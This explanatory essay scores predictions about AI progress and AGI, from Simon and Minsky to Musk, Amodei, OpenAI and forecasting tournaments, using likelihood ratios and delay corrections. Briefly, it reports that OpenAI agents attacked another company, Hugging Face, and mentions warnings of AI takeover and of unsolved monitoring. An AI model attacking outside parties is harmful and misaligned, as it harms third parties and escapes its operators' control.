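However, someone who says "soon" every year will look well informed whenever progress is fast, so eighteen months of fast progress can't show whether leaders knew something or were just optimistic as usual. A better test would be whether they predicted which abilities would come first, or warned of problems before outsiders noticed them. Narayanan and colleagues say leaders failed the second part of this test in 2024. The three critics also suggested checking every AI prediction that prominent insiders had made over ten years, which would be much better evidence than a handful of famous cases.

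### Musk's moving date

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, has given many dates for AGI. Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) quotes Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Tangermann's *Smarter Than Elon* quotes a looser version, "probably next year, within two years", which gave him until about April 2026. Neither version came true. Gizmodo reported in late 2025 that Musk now expected AGI within a couple of years, and perhaps in 2026.

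On 31 August 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. About three weeks later, he gave the end of 2027 or 2028 as the date when AI would outperform people in all fields (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*).

Marcus complains that Musk just postponed his old date by two years. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* points out that the August forecast leaves out physical work, so the complaint is slightly unfair. But the pattern is still a reason for doubt. Musk's date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it got only four months closer in 28 months. At that rate it would take more than nine more years to arrive. Two forecasts are too few for a serious extrapolation, but they show how a predicted date can stay close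 for years.

A single missed prediction proves little when the speaker said "probably". If Musk meant 60%, about four in ten such predictions should fail. He has also given later dates. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) responded to his forecast that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. That forecast could still come true.

### Code, an intern and an announcement

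Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made a forecast that is easier to check. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

He didn't make clear whose code he meant, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* gives Google's figure for April 2026. It also describes a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

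The most generous test is to count only Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied this test seven months after the forecast and concluded that the forecast had probably not come true even by that measure. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast at about the six-month mark, and Claude gave it an F.

Claude's share of the code nevertheless rose quickly. iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026) reports that it grew from single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put it at 90% in early November. The forecast therefore came true at Anthropic between about 15 and 20 months after Amodei made it. He was wrong about the date by roughly a year, but anyone who had expected AI's share to stay below half was much further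 off. Daring Fireball's writer had marked the anniversary in his calendar, expecting to laugh at the forecast, but when the date came he thought AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code.

By its own account, OpenAI met its target for an automated research intern on time. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have the intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Cawley, 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had the intern, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, had told The Information that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern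 for most tasks.

That counts as a correct prediction, but OpenAI chose the target, defined it and judged the result. People still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The definition was loose enough that OpenAI might have announced success with a somewhat weaker system.

Brockman's and Huang's announcements after the launch of GPT-6 Astra can't be scored, because neither man defined AGI. Brockman suggested that people might come to date AGI's arrival to Astra. "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters, according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). Huang's declaration is even less informative. He had already declared AGI in March, so listeners can't learn from his new declaration what Astra changed. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has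 arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, his evidence in March was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. This time he pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

The three forecasts with dates can be compared by dividing the actual wait by the promised one.

| Forecast | Promised wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any person | 20 months | More than 31 months so far | More than 1.5 |
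| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 3–6 months | 15–20 months | At least 2.5 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern | 11 months | 11 months, by its own account | 1 |

### Correcting for delay

Todd suggests a rule of thumb for such claims. People who had assumed that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done "pretty well". The actual wait was therefore about one to three times the promised wait, which gives a simple correction:

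corrected date = date of the statement + k × promised wait, with k between 1 and 3

On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast superhuman AI for all digital work within 16 months, by December 2027. If the wait is twice as long as he promised, it will arrive in April 2029, and if it is three times as long, in August 2030. OpenAI promised an automated researcher 29 months ahead, and the same multiples, from one to three, put its arrival between March 2028 and January 2033.

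Forecasters should apply the correction to the earliest version of a claim. Otherwise, a leader can avoid ever being wrong by issuing a new forecast before the old range runs out. In April 2024, Musk forecast a 20-month wait, which the rule extends to 60 months, until April 2029. Applying the rule to his similar forecast from 2026 instead would add another 16 months.

Predictions by people who aren't selling AI may need a smaller correction. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described very fast progress towards superintelligence. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which puts k between about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9) and 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7).

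### Why the correction may fail for AGI

Todd's range comes from only 18 months of results, so it was unlikely to capture a delay of more than 18 months on a six-month promise. Promises that are still unmet have no final delay yet, and some may never come true. Amodei's forecast, at 15 to 20 months, is already near the edge of the range. Marcus also recalls a decade of Musk's overoptimistic forecasts about driverless cars. No fixed value of k can correct a forecast whose date slips by a year every year.

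Short-term promises are also easier to keep because they often describe something that already partly works in the laboratory. A company that promises better coding agents in six months may have tested an early version. AGI may need a discovery that nobody has made yet, so there may be no early version to test.

AGI also requires many abilities at once, so it has to wait for the slowest. Suppose Musk's forecast depends on ten separate abilities, and each is equally likely to take anything from one to three times as long as promised. A single ability takes twice as long on average. If the delays are independent, the slowest of n abilities takes on average

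1 + 2n ÷ (n + 1)

times as long as promised. For ten abilities this is 2.8, which turns 16 months into 45 and moves the date to about May 2030. The chance that all ten arrive within twice the promised time is only about one in a thousand. If even one ability falls outside Todd's range, so will the forecast.

The correction could also be too large. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, companies may miss later deadlines by less than they missed earlier ones. Companies can also nominally fulfill a prediction of AGI by choosing a definition that is easy to meet.

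A corrected promise still depends on the leader's own date. The rule turns Hassabis's two to three years into October 2028 to October 2035, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 50% chance by around 2057. Tripling the promised time can't explain that gap, because it corrects only for speed and leaves the rest of the leader's prediction unchallenged. The rule can help in judging how far to trust a coding forecast for next year, but a timeline for AGI needs evidence that doesn't come from the leader.

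### What a statement costs the speaker

Listeners can judge a prediction better by asking what the speaker stands to lose by making it. Speakers risk the least with public promises, because if the date passes without notice, they keep whatever money and attention the promise brought in. Marcus blames journalists for this, since they usually report Musk's new dates without asking about the old ones.

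A wrong prediction costs a forecaster more if he has bet on it. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. If AI falls short, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Brundage cared only about the money, he would accept these odds only if he thought success was at least 91% likely (20 ÷ 22). He may also value the publicity, and losing money to a charity hurts less than losing it to a rival. Still, he attached a number and a date to his view and agreed to let judges decide who was right.

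Refusing a bet is harder to interpret. Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet in 2024 and again in 2026, and Musk did not respond either time. Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the 2024 stake to $10 million. But a million dollars is a smaller share of a fortune of several hundred billion than one dollar is of $100,000. Musk may have ignored the offers because they weren't worth his time.

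Spending can put a whole company at risk. Marcus quotes a critic who says that OpenAI has agreed to buy $750 billion of computing power through 2030. A company would not sign such contracts just to make a forecast look sincere, so they show that OpenAI expects enormous demand. As with valuations, though, that demand could come from useful tools that fall well short of AGI. Much of the money at risk also belongs to investors rather than to the company's leaders.

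Admissions against the speaker's own interest are usually the most informative. The seller in the used-car example praised nearly every car, so his praise was weak evidence, but he withheld it from 1% of sound cars and 10% of bad ones. If he admits that something is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and the buyer's probability that the car is sound falls from 60% to 13%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for the company's agents, although OpenAI would like people to think that they can do research. Because this admission runs against the company's interest, a forecaster can give the figure more weight than any date Altman has predicted.

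Warnings of danger are harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. A slowdown would cost OpenAI money, so the warning is good evidence that he is worried. It is weaker evidence about timelines, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also promotes it. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic likewise announced that Claude wrote 80% of its production code and called for a global way to pause AI development. A pause that binds every competitor would hurt Anthropic much less than stopping alone.

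Actions can settle some of this doubt. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. The pause slowed OpenAI in a race with its competitors, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive.

### Warnings from people with less to sell

Some of the most alarming forecasts come from people who don't run AI companies. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said superintelligence was closer than expected and nobody knew how to control it.

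Christiano's statement has implications for timelines, because AI can't take over before it is capable of doing so. He didn't say what probability he meant by "high risk", but if he meant 30%, for example, he must think there is at least a 30% chance that AI will be capable of takeover within three years.

Neither man needs to persuade investors that a product is nearly ready, which removes the most obvious reason to discount what they say. But selection affects which warnings reach the public. People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks and to be invited to lecture on them, and reporters tend to quote the most frightening sentence. Suppose only one expert in ten expects a catastrophe within three years. An organiser who picks 20 experts at random still has an 88% chance of finding at least one who does. The same calculation applies to 20 attempts by the trip-planning agent that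 succeeds once in ten. The organiser of a sceptical conference could just as easily find an expert who expects no such catastrophe.

An expert's fame doesn't show how common their views are, but their expertise still counts. Christiano and Hinton have reasons for their views, and a forecaster can examine those reasons without knowing how many experts agree. To find out how common the views are, she needs a survey of everyone in a fixed group, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

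A forecaster can follow the same few people for several years and record when they change their minds. If someone who had long expected AGI in the 2050s moved his estimate to the 2030s and explained which results had persuaded him, she would learn more from that than from another warning by someone who has been giving the same one for a decade.

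## What AI predictions made before 2020 show

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and every date that has passed was wrong under any demanding definition. Sceptics often cite this record as a reason to expect AGI to arrive late. Forecasters who use this record should check what the famous predictors actually said and who decided which predictions to count.

### The famous failures

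In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, four times as long, so even Todd's correction of up to three times would have been too small.

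Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord, an online archive of failed predictions, cites his 1965 book on automation as the source. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. However, people have a comparative advantage in the work where machines beat them by the least, so they could keep those jobs even if machines were better at everything. Simon's expectation about jobs therefore doesn't narrow his claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was wrong.

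Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may never have made the most extreme forecast of the period. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. A researcher who had spent time with Brad Darrach, the journalist, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could, with the right equipment, travel around the Moon for months. Minsky's own writing is safer to quote. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved", a forecast that failed in 1997 if a generation is 30 years.

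The mathematician I. J. Good moved his forecast back by about 16 years between 1962 and 1970. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Hinton was filmed at a 2016 conference in Toronto saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to Data Skeptic, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists in five years, but added that it might take ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, when *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reported that radiologists were still in demand. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) cites an economist's estimate that the number of radiologists in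 the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years, which was not enough to prevent a shortage.

These figures show that Hinton gave bad advice, but they are a poor test of his prediction about AI. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the advice from the prediction. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, and America's main public health insurers pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Radiologists could therefore stay busy even if software read scans better than they did. The five-year prediction failed anyway, since in 2025 most radiology models could still look for only one problem in one type of image. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that by September 2026 some systems could draft preliminary interpretations.

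AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports that Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he thinks he was off by a factor of about three. That would turn five years into 15 and move his date to 2031, so nobody can check the revised prediction yet.

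### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, because a few famous examples can't show how people usually predict. In 95 of the predictions, the predictor gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median expert's date for a group. If a prediction dated only superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. This made the predictions comparable but discarded their uncertainty. Someone who said "between 2030 and 2070" was recorded as predicting 2050, as was someone certain of that year.

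Predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, the most popular range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The data did not support a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it.

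Predictions that cluster about twenty years ahead look suspicious, because they let predictors seem relevant with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers, but they could also be honest. Suppose AGI needs a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it happens within twenty years is then 1 − 0.966^20, or 50%, so until the discovery is made, the date by which it has even odds of happening is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala point out that the timing of insights is much harder to predict than that of results from steady work, and that mathematicians rarely guess when a major problem will be solved.

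Armstrong and Sotala also claimed experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%).

Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet. The public data recorded how people had reached their predictions, in a column called "expert authority", but did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The column covered experts who relied on intuition and journalists who relied on experts, but not experts who used a model. It contained 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. Brooks and four other people appeared on both sides of the comparison between experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

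Armstrong then compared the predictions by profession.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, so the claim that experts predict like everyone else is no longer supported. The table doesn't show that experts predict better, because it records their predicted dates, not their accuracy. Some of the difference may come from career choice, since someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to work on it.

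After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely and still cluster, though less strongly. AI researchers outside the AGI field chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead only slightly more often than dates more than 75 years ahead. The correction doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor forecasts, which never depended on the spreadsheet. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predicted AGI got almost no such feedback until recent tournaments began to score forecasts of nearer events. Readers may still come across the mistaken claim about experts, since Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, two years before Grace's correction.

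### Which booms promised AGI

One of the sceptics' premises was that earlier waves of excitement did not end in AGI. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and many of the original forecasts to find out what people had predicted during those waves. The story of overhype best fits 1956 to 1973, when several leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades, partly because they thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, in part because they had learned from the earlier mistakes.

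The boom in expert systems in the early 1980s does not appear to have prompted many forecasts of human-level AI. Companies were excited about these programs, which imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. By 1986, one of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. Yet in a collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high.

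Only one AI boom before the present one clearly promised human-level AI, so a sceptic who counts every boom as a broken promise of AGI is counting too many. A single case is a poor basis for predicting how the present boom will end. That earlier boom does resemble the present more than the 1980s boom does, since leaders of the field are again predicting human-level AI within years or decades.

Muehlhauser also asked whether a careful outsider could have resisted the early optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that language translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted that he was no computer expert, responded to Minsky's bets about what machines would eventually do by asking, "how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after fewer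 than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. His guess deserves some caution because he already knew who was right.

### Failed pessimism

Pessimists have made famous mistakes too. In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya thought nobody could ever build a machine that draws probabilistic inferences. *Overconfident Pessimism* contrasts this with the work of Judea Pearl, who made such inferences central to AI in 1988. In 1974 the physicist Satosi Watanabe wrote that a computer could not recognise patterns without human help, about two decades before machine learning began to grow rapidly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might not beat people at the board game Go for a hundred years or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later.

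These quotations need as much checking as Simon's. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He is often mocked for this, but RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) points out that it was true at the time. Mortimer Taube, a librarian and pioneer of computerised indexing, said that machines could no more play chess than football, meaning that they couldn't experience the game as a person does. He didn't deny that they could choose good moves.

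*Overconfident Pessimism* describes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict but still confidently state that some technology is more than fifty years away. If prediction is that hard, they should widen their range in both directions. One reader suggested that scientists lose less prestige by wrongly predicting "not for fifty years" than by wrongly predicting "soon", which makes them look like mere enthusiasts. If so, they have an incentive to predict later dates, the opposite of a company leader's incentive.

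Another reader objected that nobody can call these scientists overconfident without also counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The post's author agreed and withdrew the accusation.

### Why lists of failures have no error rate

The same objection applies to lists of optimistic failures. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* contains only forecasts that proved far too optimistic, yet it recommends using them to calibrate expectations of current forecasts. A list of 20 failures would look the same whether it came from 25 predictions, for an error rate of 80%, or from 2,000, for an error rate that could be as low as 1%. One video chosen from 20 attempts has the same problem, because it doesn't show how many of the other attempts failed.

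Predicted dates for AGI, like waves of excitement about it, can only fail until AGI arrives. All 15 predictions that had come due in Armstrong and Sotala's data had failed, but any other predictions of AGI by those dates would have failed too. People who correctly expected no AGI by 1980 also had less reason to publish a forecast. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might arrive.

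Who collects the predictions also matters. Muehlhauser studied 65 forecasts from an edited version of the same database and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors worked with an institute that a member of the futurist circle had co-founded. Collectors who spent their time around machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

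A survey of a fixed group avoids much of this selection. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50. The largest group was right, since 2022 passed without such a system. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly, the median date was about 2014. The wait has already lasted at least 1.3 times as long as the median respondent expected, a much smaller error than the famous quotations suggest.

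Another solution is to score everything that one person predicted. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and found them surprisingly good. Kurzweil's own assessment was much less accurate, so the judges should be independent.

### How far past failures should move a date

A record of failed AGI predictions fits both the view that AGI won't come for a very long time and the view that it will merely come later than people first thought. Suppose that at the end of 1960 a forecaster gave Simon's date a 50% chance and split the rest equally between these two views.

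| Possibility | Probability in 1960 | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Probability after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon: by 1980 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Later than first thought: any year from 1981 to 2060, all equally likely | 25% | 34 ÷ 80 = 42.5% | 30% |
| Never soon: not before 2100 | 25% | 100% | 70% |

The 66 years without AGI rule out Simon's date, but they favour "never soon" over "later than first thought" by a ratio of only about 2.4. They would favour neither if she had always assumed that a delay would last until at least 2027. One piece of evidence about today's AI that favoured "later than first thought" by a ratio of 3 would outweigh the whole record, raising the probability of that view from 30% to 56%.

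Whether five or five hundred people predicted AGI by 1980 makes no difference to this calculation. All their predictions failed because AGI did not arrive, and a forecaster who treats each failure as separate evidence for a late date is counting that one fact repeatedly.

The failed predictions are more informative about the methods behind them. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that warned of the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a simple program that works will lead to a truly intelligent machine. Dostert's forecast after the 1954 translation demonstration rested on this mistake. Anyone who reasons this way today deserves little trust, whatever date they predict. But a forecaster who discards such a prediction should return to her other evidence, which may point to an early or a late date.

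Successful scepticism also applies to particular methods. Muehlhauser thinks that Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of AI were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus was criticising the programming techniques of the time, which relied on explicit rules, whereas today's models learn from data. Sceptics who cite him now need to show that the new methods have the same faults. *AI prediction case study 2* adds that computer scientists had good reasons to dismiss him in 1965, because outsiders who criticise a technical field are usually wrong. They should still have been less certain of their own conclusions, even if they didn't accept his.

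## How forecasts of AI made since 2021 have scored

Until recently, people who predicted AI's progress rarely found out whether they were right. Since 2021, researchers have asked large groups to forecast results due within a few years, kept every answer and scored it. Most of these forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow. They overestimated some of its effects on the wider world and underestimated others.

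### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 have come due. Four of those were about AI test results: reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

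| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. The last column is a likelihood ratio, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now lean towards the experts on AI. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this assumes the results were independent, and all four depended on rapid improvement in large language models. The true combined ratio is probably much nearer 4 than 65.

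The experts may also have been lucky in their subject. Participants overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did so by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists may be hopeful about their own fields, which would make their forecasts more accurate when a field is advancing quickly.

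Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

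### The survey that got the benchmarks nearly right

The publication AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 people did. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the sample was not representative. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

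| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

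The survey's combined median forecast for FrontierMath was right partly because opposite errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement guessed far too low, and people who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high.

The Cybench forecasts missed partly because some respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny, but the companies published them.

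The forecast for revenue missed by the most. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents had in effect forecast 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest.

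Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges test calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the true value, but only 58% of those for revenue did, so as a group the respondents were fairly well calibrated on benchmarks but overconfident about revenue. The average over seven questions was 77%.

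### The expert panel and Todd's scores

On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

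Panellists also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR's November figure for the 50% horizon, about a working week, suggests that this milestone is close or already past, even though 80% horizons are much shorter. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by then.

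Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. His own forecasts were higher than most, and the two that clearly failed were both far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
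| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Not yet due, possibly too high |

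Todd has a stake in this result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress makes that article look restrained. He chose which of the article's informal claims to grade and graded them himself, concluding that about three were on track and that progress had outpaced three or four others. His panel forecasts are better evidence because he made them formally and other people run the benchmarks.

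Anyone who scores forecasts before their deadline will also find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters erred equally often in both directions. Progress in AI may show by September that a forecast for December was too low, but a forecast that was too high can't fail until December. Todd's revenue forecast, the one he thinks may have been too high, is still undecided for this reason. This bias can't explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, and it doesn't affect the AI Digest survey, whose year had ended. But it is a reason to wait for the full results before saying how far off the panel was.

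Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast something halfway between it and the old one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved may be about to rise quickly.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% a year later, which means the odds of solving a problem rose about 33-fold, from 0.02 to 0.67. Another 33-fold rise would bring the odds to 22 and the score to 96% by the end of 2026, while adding another 38 percentage points would bring the score to 78%. By September it was already 94%. One benchmark picked in hindsight doesn't prove that odds always grow steadily, but forecasters who think in percentage points will tend to predict progress too late whenever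 scores start low.

### The researchers who said 2054

AI researchers made the most striking error. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 1,580 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey.

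The researchers' median of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution in 2026. If the chance is the same every year, even odds over 29 years imply a chance of about 4% in the first 21 months. Todd, who was much more optimistic than most, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had asked experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

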